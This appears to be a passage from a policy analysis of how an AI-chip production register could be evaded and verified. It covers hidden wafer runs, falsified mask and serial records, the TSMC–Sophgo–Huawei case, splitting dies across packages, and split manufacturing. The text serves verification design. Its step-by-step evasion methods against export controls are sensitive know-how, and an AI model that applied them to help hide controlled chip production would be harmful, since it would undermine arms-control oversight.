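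A company that designs its own chips and owns both the mask shop and the plant has no such outsider to worry about. Samsung and Intel both make some chips of their own design. Their governments could still prosecute them for breaking the agreement, but a government that wanted the chips might not. If it had ordered the run itself, it could also make separate companies cooperate, forbid their staff to talk and supply false paperwork.

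Legal separation between a chip designer and its foundry would not reassure a rival government if their own government wanted to hide production. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that Huawei has relied mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC for its domestically made AI chip, including tens of thousands of wafers of the main processor die. Washington would be unlikely to trust SMIC to report a run that Beijing wanted to hide, and Beijing would have the same doubt about an American plant.

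The problem also affects schemes that check only how data centres use their chips. A comment on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes one such scheme, objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The reply agreed that this was important but treated it as out of scope, and expected the solutions to be more political than technical. One political solution is to limit who can acquire a full supply chain. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, recommends stricter limits on sales of chipmaking machines than on sales of chips, because a country could build up its own industry and then withdraw from the treaty. Another political solution is to close any plant that refuses adequate access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*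 (2025) suggests confirming such a shutdown with satellite images and electricity monitoring.

### What a hidden run would leave behind

Making Skua would leave traces in several sets of records, most of which belong to the companies under suspicion.

| Record | Who keeps it | Sign of an unregistered run | How to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-writer log | Mask shop | A mask with no registration number | Delete the entry, or use another design's number |
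| Mask inventory | Mask shop and fab | A mask that matches no registered design | Leave the mask off the list, or copy an identifier |
| Masks loaded in each lithography machine | Fab | An unknown mask, or a known one that prints too many wafers | Edit the machine's reports |
| Wafers started and shipped | Fab; suppliers and customers hold part of it | Wafers that nobody can account for | Call them scrap or test wafers, or buy blanks secretly |
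| Chip serial numbers | Fab or test company | A chip whose number is not in the record | Omit the chip, or reuse a genuine number |

The first chance to notice an undeclared design is at the mask shop. The most detailed masks can each take around ten hours to write. If 20 of Skua's 80 masks took that long, they would occupy one mask-writing machine for more than eight days. A verifier with its own meter on the machine could ask what the machine had been writing during those hours.

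A fab's lithography machines already track their masks. The trade association SEMI's E109 standard covers how they identify masks and record their use. Plants that use 300-millimetre wafers require it, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*. The machines report where each mask is and when the fab assigns it to a lot of wafers. The patent *Reticle management system* describes a central database that holds each mask's history and the date it entered use. Fabs need such systems because they may have thousands of masks in circulation and up to 50 exposure layers per product, according to Silicon Saxony's *Reticle logistics automation*.

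So a verifier could learn which masks printed which wafers without inventing new instruments. But the machines send their reports to the fab's computer, where the fab can change them. The verifier would want a sealed device that copies and signs each report as it leaves the machine. Even an unaltered report gives only the mask's identifier, and Westmark could put Tern's identifiers on Skua's masks.

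That trick would make Tern's masks appear to have printed more wafers than Alder received as Terns, so Westmark would have to invent scrapped Terns to explain the difference. Westmark could easily falsify any one of these records, but the false entries would have to agree with each other and with the records of suppliers and customers.

The verifier could count wafers using Baker's instruments on the machines and checks at the exits. Baker also suggests looking for undeclared purchases of materials. The count has to include any connected buildings. SemiAnalysis reports that two of SMIC's plants, which US regulators treat as separate, share an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. An inspector who watched only one plant's exit could miss wafers that started there and left through the other.

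Counting is also the only way to catch a foundry that secretly makes extra Terns from the registered masks, because the extra chips would match the deposited design. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) similarly notes that overproduced memory chips should have the same measurable features as authentic ones if the foundry has not altered the layout.

### Two hundred wafers among twenty thousand

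Suppose a plant starts 20,000 wafers a month and hides 1 percent of them, or 200. A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the die in an H100. The hidden wafers would then hold 12,800 dies a month, counting defective ones. If 70 percent work, the plant makes about 9,000 undeclared working chips a month, or about 107,000 a year.

If each chip performs like an H100, one hidden wafer yields the equivalent of about 45 H100s, nearly three times the 16-H100 threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so a month's output from the hidden run could fit in one building too small to detect reliably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by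 the end of 2025. The hidden run would need about six years to match the median estimate of 660,000.

Wasil and colleagues' upper limit on a plant's output is based on its floor area and machines. It would not reveal the 200 wafers, because no plant runs so close to its maximum that 1 percent would stand out.

The plant could explain the missing wafers as scrap. Foundries seldom publish their scrap rates, so this example assumes 2 percent, or 400 wafers a month. The 200 hidden wafers would raise that to 600. Accidents often ruin an entire 25-wafer lot at once, so 400 wafers might mean 16 ruined lots in an average month. Chance alone would typically shift the monthly total by about four lots, or 100 wafers, in either direction, so a month with 600 would be suspicious but would not be proof. Over a year, though, the hidden run would add 2,400 wafers to an expected 4,800, while chance would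 typically shift the total by only about 350.

That comparison works only if the verifier knows the plant's true scrap rate. If a plant had hidden wafers since the agreement began, it would report a steady 3 percent, and nobody outside could tell that the true rate was 2 percent. The plant could instead record the hidden run as test wafers, which plants use to check machines and develop processes and which never become products. The US chip industry has already asked for foundries' own test chips to be exempt from the foundry due diligence rule. If a register granted the same exemption, a plant could avoid declaring a design by labeling its chips as test chips.

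It would be safer to ask for the wafers themselves. Every wafer the plant started would have to leave through a monitored exit, still be in process, or go to a locked store where inspectors could count it. Baker proposes that inspectors and cameras be present when companies destroy old AI chips, and the same arrangement would suit scrapped wafers. The plant might fill the store with spoiled blanks, so inspectors would need to examine some wafers under a microscope to confirm that they carried the recorded design.

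Checking masks avoids the argument about scrap rates, because a fab has no innocent reason to print a product from an unregistered mask. Suppose that inspectors stop a lithography machine at a random moment each day and have its mask compared with the registered layout. If Skua takes up 1 percent of the machines' printing time, the inspectors have a 26 percent chance of catching one of its masks within 30 days and a 97 percent chance within a year. These odds assume that the fab cannot remove the mask when it sees the inspectors coming.

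The hidden dies also need other parts. If each takes six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 9,000 dies a month need 54,000 stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of this memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators use. An honest supplier would likely notice an unexplained order of that size. A state could get around this by stockpiling memory, developing its own or accepting a slower chip that doesn't use it.

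### Serial numbers burned into chips

An unregistered chip that leaves the fab unnoticed could still be detected later by its serial number. According to nacicankaya, the Electronic Chip ID standard typically records a die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer. The fab burns the number into tiny fuses when it tests the wafer, before packaging. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. If the fab has to give the verifier its list of numbers, an accelerator whose number is not on the list needs an explanation.

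Nobody can restore a blown fuse. Someone could spoil a chip's serial number by blowing more fuses, but to write a chosen number they would have to expose the die and rework its circuitry with an ion beam. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless warn that basic serial numbers "are not adversarially robust". The fuses protect the number only after the fab has burned it, and a dishonest fab can burn any number it likes. It could give each Skua the serial number of a genuine Tern, and inspectors would discover the duplicate number only if they read both chips.

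Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the identity with a secret key or a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes an architecture that combines the outputs of several such circuits into one 256-bit identity and refuses to register the same chip twice. The architecture also guards against a dishonest test facility that copies the identity during registration and uses it to enrol a counterfeit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says these circuits need more research before a chip registry could depend on them.

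Even if each chip had a perfect identity, the fab could leave some chips unenrolled. Some designers therefore build in a lock, so that a chip won't work until its owner has enrolled it. *ICtoken* (2024) supports such locks as a defence against foundries that make extra chips without the designer's knowledge. But in Skua's case, the designer is part of the scheme and would leave the lock out.

### A fingerprint of TSMC's records

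Someone could also tamper with the list of serial numbers. nacicankaya worries that an employee could help smugglers by deleting records of diverted chips from a production database, and mentions a network that US authorities shut down in December 2025 after it had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC put its chips' serial numbers in a Merkle tree and publish the top hash after each batch, so that nobody could alter old entries unnoticed, and argues that TSMC should start soon because a hash published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it.

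nacicankaya infers that TSMC has such records. The post documents the serial-number standard and how the fuses work, but cites nothing from TSMC about its own archive. nacicankaya writes in the title that TSMC "most definitely" has a record of all its AI chips, but in the text writes "in all likelihood". The inference is based on the standard being more than ten years old and on a foundry needing some way to trace manufacturing faults. These reasons make the records plausible, but don't show how long TSMC keeps them or whether they cover every AI chip.

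A commitment also cannot correct a record that was false from the start. If TSMC left out 200 wafers before publishing the hash, the hash would only protect the incomplete list from later changes. nacicankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived", since someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them, and to pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is convincing for chips that TSMC made years before any agreement, but much weaker for chips made afterwards, when a government would have an obvious reason to hide some. The proposal is therefore most useful for establishing how many chips already exist, and only for those that TSMC made.

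For new production, if each number includes the lot and wafer, the verifier can also check the list for gaps, since a full list would contain every wafer in every lot. A careful cheater would remove whole lots and renumber the rest before committing to the list, so the verifier would have to compare the list with an independent count of wafers.

### Printing without masks

A cheat could avoid mask records by drawing Skua directly on the wafer with electron beams, as researchers and some makers of specialised chips already do for small quantities. This is slow because the beams write the pattern piece by piece, whereas a lithography machine can use a mask to print a whole die in a fraction of a second.

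The Dutch company Mapper spent years trying to speed up electron-beam writing with a machine that used thousands of beams at once. The company aimed for about one wafer an hour but went bankrupt in 2018. Even at that speed, writing 80 layers on each of 200 wafers a month would take 16,000 machine-hours, or 22 machines running day and night, which a verifier who counted the machines in the plant would notice.

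Smaller runs would be harder to rule out. One such machine could finish nine wafers a month, or about 400 working chips at the same yield, if it could draw features as fine as Skua needs. A cheat could also print most layers with a registered design's masks and write only a few layers directly. If changing ten layers were enough to turn the registered design into the undeclared one, 200 wafers would need only three machines. The agreement should require plants to declare direct-write machines and log their use as they do for lithography machines.

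### Employees, resident inspectors and intelligence agencies

Someone who works on a hidden run could report it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But a determined government could stop employees from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

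Whether insiders will report an undeclared design depends on how many know about it and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues say of whistleblowers in AI development. Suppose each person who knows about Skua has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 98 percent if 200 people know, but 45 percent if only 30 do. A modern fab may need to tell few people, since automated systems move wafers and masks in closed boxes and technicians may not know which design is inside. A government could also choose the 30 for their loyalty, in which case 2 percent would be too high.

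Inspectors could instead stay at the plant permanently. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, and permanent teams at so few sites seem affordable. Ansari's objection that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring is a serious problem for data centres, but less so for this few plants. Scher and Thiergart rate continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. Resident inspectors could choose masks at random, guard the scrap store and watch the exits. The plant could also be required to hold finished wafers for a few days before shipping, so that it could not empty the building ahead of a check.

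Nuclear inspections give some idea of what to expect. Baker found no known case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Baker also counts four countries where the IAEA investigated secret facilities, but its routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Almost all of these cases involved countries that had not brought into force the stronger Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. With that access, inspectors might have found more on their own.

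## Could a restricted design be registered as something else?

To hide a production run, a fab has to falsify many records consistently. Alder could avoid the need for this by registering its second accelerator, Skua, and lying on the form about what the chip is. The masks would then carry a valid number, and Westmark's wafer counts would add up. Something similar seems to have happened at TSMC, which held the complete layout of a chip ordered by the Chinese designer Sophgo and made it anyway.

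### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei launched the Ascend 910, an AI processor, in 2019. TSMC made its main die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, until September 2020, when US export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC die in a later Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, the analysts traced the die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds. They suspected that a Chinese company had packaged the processor using a copy of TSMC's technique, which would mean TSMC never handled the finished product.

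Unnamed sources told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* describes Sophgo as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain, which designs bitcoin-mining chips. Sophgo claims more than ten research sites across China. It is a real chip company that sells AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, so an order for an AI chip would not have looked strange.

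TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the US Commerce Department. It contacted the department only after TechInsights' finding, though it called this proactive, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. In November 2024, the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI. In January 2025, the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei.

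Sophgo denies any direct or indirect business with Huawei and gave TSMC a report that it said proved this. Huawei says it never launched the 910B. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That is compatible with the teardown if TSMC believed the dies were for Sophgo.

A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the next processor, the 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies that fit either processor, and that this stock met its needs through 2024 and 2025. The TechInsights finding therefore does not show that TSMC was still supplying the dies.

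Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, also estimated nearly 3 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the figure at more than 2 million, citing government officials. These figures are compatible, but none comes from published TSMC records. In a letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. That is about $170 per die.

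The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million of wafers would allow a fine of $1 billion. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported a possible fine of that size in April, when the government had taken no public action against TSMC. In December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but cited only the April news report. The committee still called the penalty "potential" in its August 2026 letter.

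BIS has settled other cases. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials about $252 million over equipment for the Chinese foundry SMIC, the maximum for that case and the second-highest penalty it had imposed in a stand-alone action, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that Bosch agreed to pay that amount for selling Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software. Bosch had reported itself, and its penalty was half the value of the sales rather than double.

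| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 910B and 910C contain TSMC dies | Established by TechInsights' teardowns |
| Sophgo ordered the matching die | Reported from unnamed sources; the US government later restricted Sophgo |
| Sophgo acted for Huawei | Asserted by the House committee; denied by Sophgo |
| Huawei obtained 2 to 3 million dies | Estimated by outside researchers and unnamed officials |
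| TSMC broke export rules | Under investigation, with no published finding as of August 2026 |

### What registration would have changed

If a tape-out register had existed when Sophgo placed the order, Sophgo would have named itself as the designer and TSMC would have named Sophgo as its customer. The two filings would have matched because TSMC was repeating what Sophgo had told it. Sophgo could have given the true die size, transistor count and purpose, leaving the owner as the only wrong entry, and every test of a finished chip would have been consistent with the form.

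How much a false declaration matters depends on the agreement. If the United States and China had agreed to limit the number of AI chips each could have, Sophgo's order would have counted towards China's total even though the chips were really Huawei's. But an export control aimed at Huawei fails if the declared owner is false.

Registration would have made the investigation easier. After the teardown, a verifier with Sophgo's deposited design file could have compared it with the Huawei die and identified the order without asking TSMC, which had reason to worry about the answer. But someone would still have had to open a Huawei processor first. To stop the order before production, the verifier would have had to suspect the form was false when Sophgo filed it.

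### Finding the real owner

The usual way to detect a false owner is to trace who controls the company. This can expose shell companies, which seem to be common. *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026) reports that Taiwan is investigating 166 cases. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches, and that poor screening let it obtain a server processor on the more advanced 5-nanometre process.

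Tracing shareholders would have revealed less in Sophgo's case. Sophgo was openly a Chinese company with its own engineers and products, so its ownership records could have been accurate even if it was ordering chips for someone else. The verifier would have had to ask who designed the chip, who paid for it and who received it.

A company that designed a chip should have the code, test results and change history. The verifier could ask the company's engineers to make a small change to the circuit under supervision. A front company that had received only a finished layout would struggle to do this, although the real owner could lend it the code and a few engineers.

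Tracking the chips after they ship would be harder to defeat. If Huawei received 2.9 million dies over 2023 and 2024, it received about 120,000 a month. A company selling video-analysis chips would have had to show products and customers for all of them. Under the MIRI draft treaty, each processor would also have needed a declared location that inspectors could visit. This check works only after the first chips ship, but it could have stopped the order within months.

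### Comparing a new layout with old ones

A designer can also lie about what a chip is for, and the US definition of a controlled AI chip gives designers a reason to do so. A chip with a performance score of 4,640 on a 400-square-millimetre die has a performance density of 11.6 per square millimetre. This is above the limit of 5.92, so the chip is controlled if its designer intends it for data centres. The density limit doesn't apply to a chip that nobody designed or marketed for data centres, unless its total score reaches 4,800. The designer could therefore avoid the control by calling the same chip a games processor.

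A verifier could test a declared purpose by checking whether the layout resembles a known accelerator. The simplest search compares hashes of small windows of the layout, as Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault propose for finding differences between files. This finds exact copies, but if Alder moved a whole block sideways by half a window, none of the block's hashes would match.

A more tolerant search describes each logic cell by its type and by the types and distances of its nearest neighbours. These small patterns stay the same when a block moves. The verifier turns each pattern into a number, so that a layout becomes a set of numbers, and measures the overlap between two sets *A* and *B* as

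J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of patterns in both layouts divided by the number in either. Suppose Tern and Skua each have 10 million distinct patterns, of which they share 6 million. There are then 14 million distinct patterns between them, and J is 43 percent.

The library can store a short summary of each layout instead of every pattern, using MinHash, a method search engines have long used to find near-copies of web pages. The software applies 1,000 different hash functions to all the patterns in a layout and keeps the smallest result from each, which takes about 8 kilobytes per layout. For any one function, the chance that two layouts have the same smallest result is J, the share of all their distinct patterns that appear in both. If 430 of the 1,000 results match, J is about 43 percent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

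The search should compare designs block by block, because Alder could otherwise lower the overlap by surrounding Tern's circuits with unrelated ones. It should also ignore licensed blocks, since two unrelated chips may contain the same memory from Larch. Some unrelated designs will still match by chance. If one in 1,000 looks similar, searching a library of 5,000 designs would produce five false matches per filing. A library of 100 known accelerators would produce about one for every ten filings, which experts could handle.

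The verifier cannot run this search on a commitment, so Alder would have to bring Skua's layout to the sealed room once for the software to compute the 1,000 results. The library would also have to include accelerators that predate the register, or a designer could reuse one without producing a match.

### Why redrawing a circuit weakens the match

Designers can lay out the same circuit in very different ways. If Alder reran the placement and routing software with a new floor plan, most cells would get new neighbours. The verifier would then have to extract the netlist and describe each gate by the gates it connects to instead of by its neighbours, because those connections would largely stay the same.

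Moving the circuit to another process changes the connections as well. The new foundry supplies different cells, and the design software may replace three simple gates with one complex gate. Memories usually shrink less than logic on a newer process, so the new layout is not a smaller copy of the old one. The larger structure remains, such as the number of cores, the size of each memory and the way data moves between them.

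| What the designer does | Do the shapes match? | Do the gate connections match? | Does the larger structure match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves whole blocks | Yes, within each block | Yes | Yes |
| Places and routes the circuit again | Only in blocks supplied as finished layout | Mostly | Yes |
| Moves the circuit to another process | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Designs a new circuit for the same job | No | No | Perhaps |

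A match on structure alone is weak evidence. Suppose Tern has 64 cores, each with 3,640 multipliers. A chip with exactly those numbers would be suspicious, but Alder could build 60 slightly larger cores instead. Honest competitors also tend to arrive at similar structures because they are solving the same problem. The verifier should treat such a match as a reason to inspect the chip, not as proof that the form is false.

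*Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues that TSMC unwittingly remade the original 2019 die, while the 910B and 910C use dies that Huawei redesigned for SMIC. If so, TSMC could have caught the order by comparing its layout with the one it had already manufactured. But the original die used N7+, which prints some layers with EUV light, and TechInsights traced the die in the 910B to N7HPC, which has different design rules. If both accounts are right, someone had redrawn the layout, and an exact comparison would have missed the match.

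The looser search might still have worked, since Shilov reports in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910. It is not publicly known whether TSMC ran any such comparison. Shilov acknowledged that using an intermediary had apparently worked, although Tom's Hardware had argued just before that nobody could slip so complex a design past TSMC that way.

Comparison with a library of earlier designs cannot identify a design that has no predecessor. If Skua were entirely new, the verifier would have to judge from its circuits whether the declared purpose was accurate.

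### Measuring what the form describes

The best way to catch a false technical description is to measure the design and the chips made from it. Suppose Alder declares that Skua performs 250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 4,000, but it is as fast as an H100, which scores nearly four times as much. Counting the design's multipliers in the sealed room could reveal this before Westmark made any masks, and the verifier could then test the first chips.

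Alder's own software should not control the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and an accelerator's software could similarly slow the chip only while it is being tested. The count from the layout is harder to manipulate than the test result.

Sophgo's statements to TSMC about its chip's performance are not public. The House committee wrote in its letter that before the 2025 foundry rule, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to foundries about specifications and end users, but it did not quote anything Sophgo wrote. Heim thinks the design alone should have stopped TSMC from making the chip for any company headquartered in China. The published figures for the original Ascend 910 support this. Huawei advertised 256 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,096, and the main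 die measured about 456 square millimetres. The score per square millimetre is therefore about 9, above the density limit that took effect in November 2023. If Sophgo's die was similar, a foundry that measured it instead of relying on a datasheet would have found that the chip needed a licence.

Such checks take time. After BIS made it harder in November 2026 for foundries to clear chips from designers it had not vetted, TSMC paused several shipments to review them, including some for designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A register that measured every chip would cause similar delays, so it should reserve the full count for large dies.

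### New wiring on a registered chip

A form that is accurate when Alder files it can become false later. Designers often scatter spare gates across a chip so they can fix a fault by changing only the wiring. Alder could misuse this practice by registering Skua with half of its multiplier arrays disconnected and describing them as spares. After the verifier approved the chip, Alder could order a few new masks to connect them.

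A wiring change would be quick, because a fab can hold wafers with finished transistors and add the wiring later. It would also be easy to overlook in an amendment that showed only the revised layers, since a few added wires can switch on a very large circuit.

When a designer registers an amendment to a large chip, the verifier should therefore repeat its count on the complete revised layout. It should also count disconnected multipliers as working from the start. Alder would then gain nothing by connecting them later, but an honest designer could still use a few thousand spare gates for repairs.

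That rule fails for a chip whose lower layers contain only a regular grid of transistors. Some companies make such chips in advance and give each customer different wiring, so there are no multipliers to count until the wiring exists. The verifier would need a separate declaration for each set of wiring masks.

### Cores that someone can switch back on

Chip companies often sell processors with some parts disabled, because a large die is likely to have a few faults. Most of Huawei's 910B and 910C processors ship with some of their computing units disabled, according to *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Companies also disable working parts to make a cheaper product or to meet a legal limit.

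Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scores about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China. It then released the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700. Both cards use the same die, which has 144 processing units, but the 4090 has 128 of them active and the 4090 D has 114. A verifier who read only the layout would see no difference between the two cards.

Whether a disabled unit can be turned back on depends on how the designer disabled it. A blown fuse is very hard to restore, but an update can remove a limit set in software. In 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally published a driver that removed it. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers can pay to activate later.

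The safest approach is to classify each design by its maximum capability, with every unit active at the highest clock speed the chip can sustain. Both Nvidia cards would then score about 5,950, which overstates the weaker card by about 26 percent. This method also counts defective units as working. Under a limit on the total number of chips, that could heavily penalize a company whose dies have many faults.

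An agreement could give a lower rating to chips on which the designer has permanently disabled some units. The designer would have to show which fuse disables each unit and that no software can bypass it. The verifier would then test randomly chosen chips after sale, since a dishonest company could leave the fuses intact on some of them. Without that evidence, the agreement should rate the chips as if every unit worked.

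### Chips whose use the layout does not settle

Graphics processors create a different problem, because the same circuits can run games and train AI models. A designer who registers such a chip as a games processor may be describing its market accurately. Neither a teardown nor a library of layouts can show how a future buyer will use it.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that customers configure into a particular circuit after they buy it. Its layout shows a grid of configurable logic, memories and built-in multipliers. Customers later load a file that connects these parts, and they can change it every day.

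The register could classify both kinds of chip by their maximum performance, regardless of declared purpose. Suppose a large FPGA has 12,000 built-in multipliers running at 800 megahertz, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle. It could perform about 19 trillion operations per second, for a score of about 307 at 16 bits. A buyer would need 36 of them to match one Tern, even before losses from connecting them. The verifier would also have to add any multipliers a customer could build from the configurable logic, and separately count the dedicated AI processors in some newer FPGAs.

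This rule would bring many ordinary graphics cards under an AI agreement. Their makers would object, with some justification, since most buyers only want to play games. The agreement could exempt cards sold singly and require sellers to report large orders, but the verifier would then depend on sales records for those chips. A buyer could avoid being reported by ordering through several companies, much as Huawei is alleged to have ordered its dies through Sophgo.

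## Could a design be split so that no single registration reveals it?

Alder could try to hide an accelerator without misstating its owner or purpose by registering its parts separately and describing each one truthfully. It could build the processor from several dies, have two fabs make different layers of one die, or spread the parts among several companies and foundries.

### Several small dies in one package

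Suppose Alder designs a third accelerator, Petrel, with 36 billion transistors. As a single die, Petrel would exceed the 30-billion limit in the US foundry rule. So Alder designs a die with 12 billion transistors and orders three copies for each processor. A packaging company mounts the three dies side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose dense wiring lets them work as one chip. Alder registers the die as 418-1-0 and gives its true size and transistor count, but doesn't mention the plan to join three of them.

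A packager that reports to the verifier would see all three dies and report 36 billion transistors. BIS foresaw this trick, so its limit applies to the whole package. The performance score gives a second check. The table assumes that Petrel is meant for data centres and performs as well per transistor as Tern.

| Dies per processor | Transistors in each die | Score of each die | Under 30 billion? | Under the US performance limits? |
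|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 billion | 6,720 | No | No |
| 3 | 12 billion | 2,240 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 7.2 billion | 1,344 | Yes | Yes |

Splitting a chip reduces its score and area by the same factor, so the score per square millimetre stays at about 18.7. That is far above the density limit of 5.92 for data-centre chips that score at least 1,600. Alder would need five dies to bring the score of each below 1,600.

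Splitting costs Alder little. The dies are identical, so it needs only one mask set. The circuits that link the dies take up some area, and the packaging becomes harder. Epoch AI notes that a package with more parts has more ways to fail, and that each failure wastes more expensive silicon. But small dies are more likely to be free of defects, so honest companies split their chips too.

### Why Huawei's dies shrank

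Huawei's recent processors show how hard it would be to infer a motive from die size. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the smaller dies is yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei is expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950, and large dies are especially costly on a less mature process.

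If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of flawless dies shrinks exponentially as die area increases. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would be flawless, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies.

The smaller dies would not have passed the US test in any case. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. By BIS's quick method, a 400-square-millimetre die could therefore hold 45 billion transistors, and Huawei would have needed dies smaller than about 265 square millimetres to be sure of passing. A verifier who treated every reduction in die size as suspicious would have raised a false alarm.

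### Joining the dies where nobody counts them

The package count fails if the packager doesn't report to the verifier. Alder could send its wafers to a packager outside the agreement, which would join the dies in secret. The US presumption guards against this, because a designer that is neither approved nor authorized needs the foundry or an approved packager to confirm the count. BIS's original list had 24 approved packagers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A register could use a similar list and treat any bare die sent to an unlisted packager as part of an accelerator.

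The presumption works only if foundries believe it is in force. In its August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might feel free to export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. The worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. The committee believed TSMC and others were still complying but urged BIS to state that the requirement remains in effect.

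Alder could also have an approved packager put each Petrel die in its own package. The packager would truthfully report 12 billion transistors per package, and Alder would then mount three packages on a circuit board. The current US test stops at the finished package. BIS's October 2023 warning sign also covered computers and electronic assemblies, but one Petrel board would still have been below its threshold of 50 billion transistors.

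Links across a circuit board carry much less data than an interposer, so the three packages would work together less efficiently. But AI companies already spread their work over many packages. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors across 16 racks to make up for weaker individual chips.

A limit on each package will therefore always create an incentive to split designs, whereas a limit on total performance is much harder to evade this way. Alder would cross the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s with 38 complete Petrels or with the same silicon packaged separately as 114 dies. A limit on total performance works only if the register records a performance score even for small dies that need only a short entry.

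### Two fabs for one die

Engineers developed split manufacturing to protect designers from foundries they don't trust. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers. A trusted fab, which can be older and cheaper, then adds the remaining wiring to the same wafers. The first foundry never receives the whole circuit, so it cannot easily copy the design or tamper with it. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* traces the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford wrote in about 2006 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, later ran a programme that supported much of the research.

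Alder could turn this against a verifier by having Westmark make the lower layers while a fab outside the agreement adds the rest. But the two processes have to fit together. The second fab's vias must land on the first fab's top wires with some margin, so those wires must be at least as wide as

*V* + 2*E*,

where *V* is the width of a via and *E* is the margin on each side. If the older fab makes vias 100 nanometres wide and needs a margin of 20, the wires must be at least 140 nanometres wide. The thinnest wires on Westmark's process are less than 20 nanometres wide, so the handover could happen only at an upper layer with much wider wires. Modern processes have further rules that make the fit harder still.

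Memory is another reason to split high up. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, and Larch would have to redesign Alder's memory blocks if the split came any lower. A higher split lets Westmark see more of the circuit.

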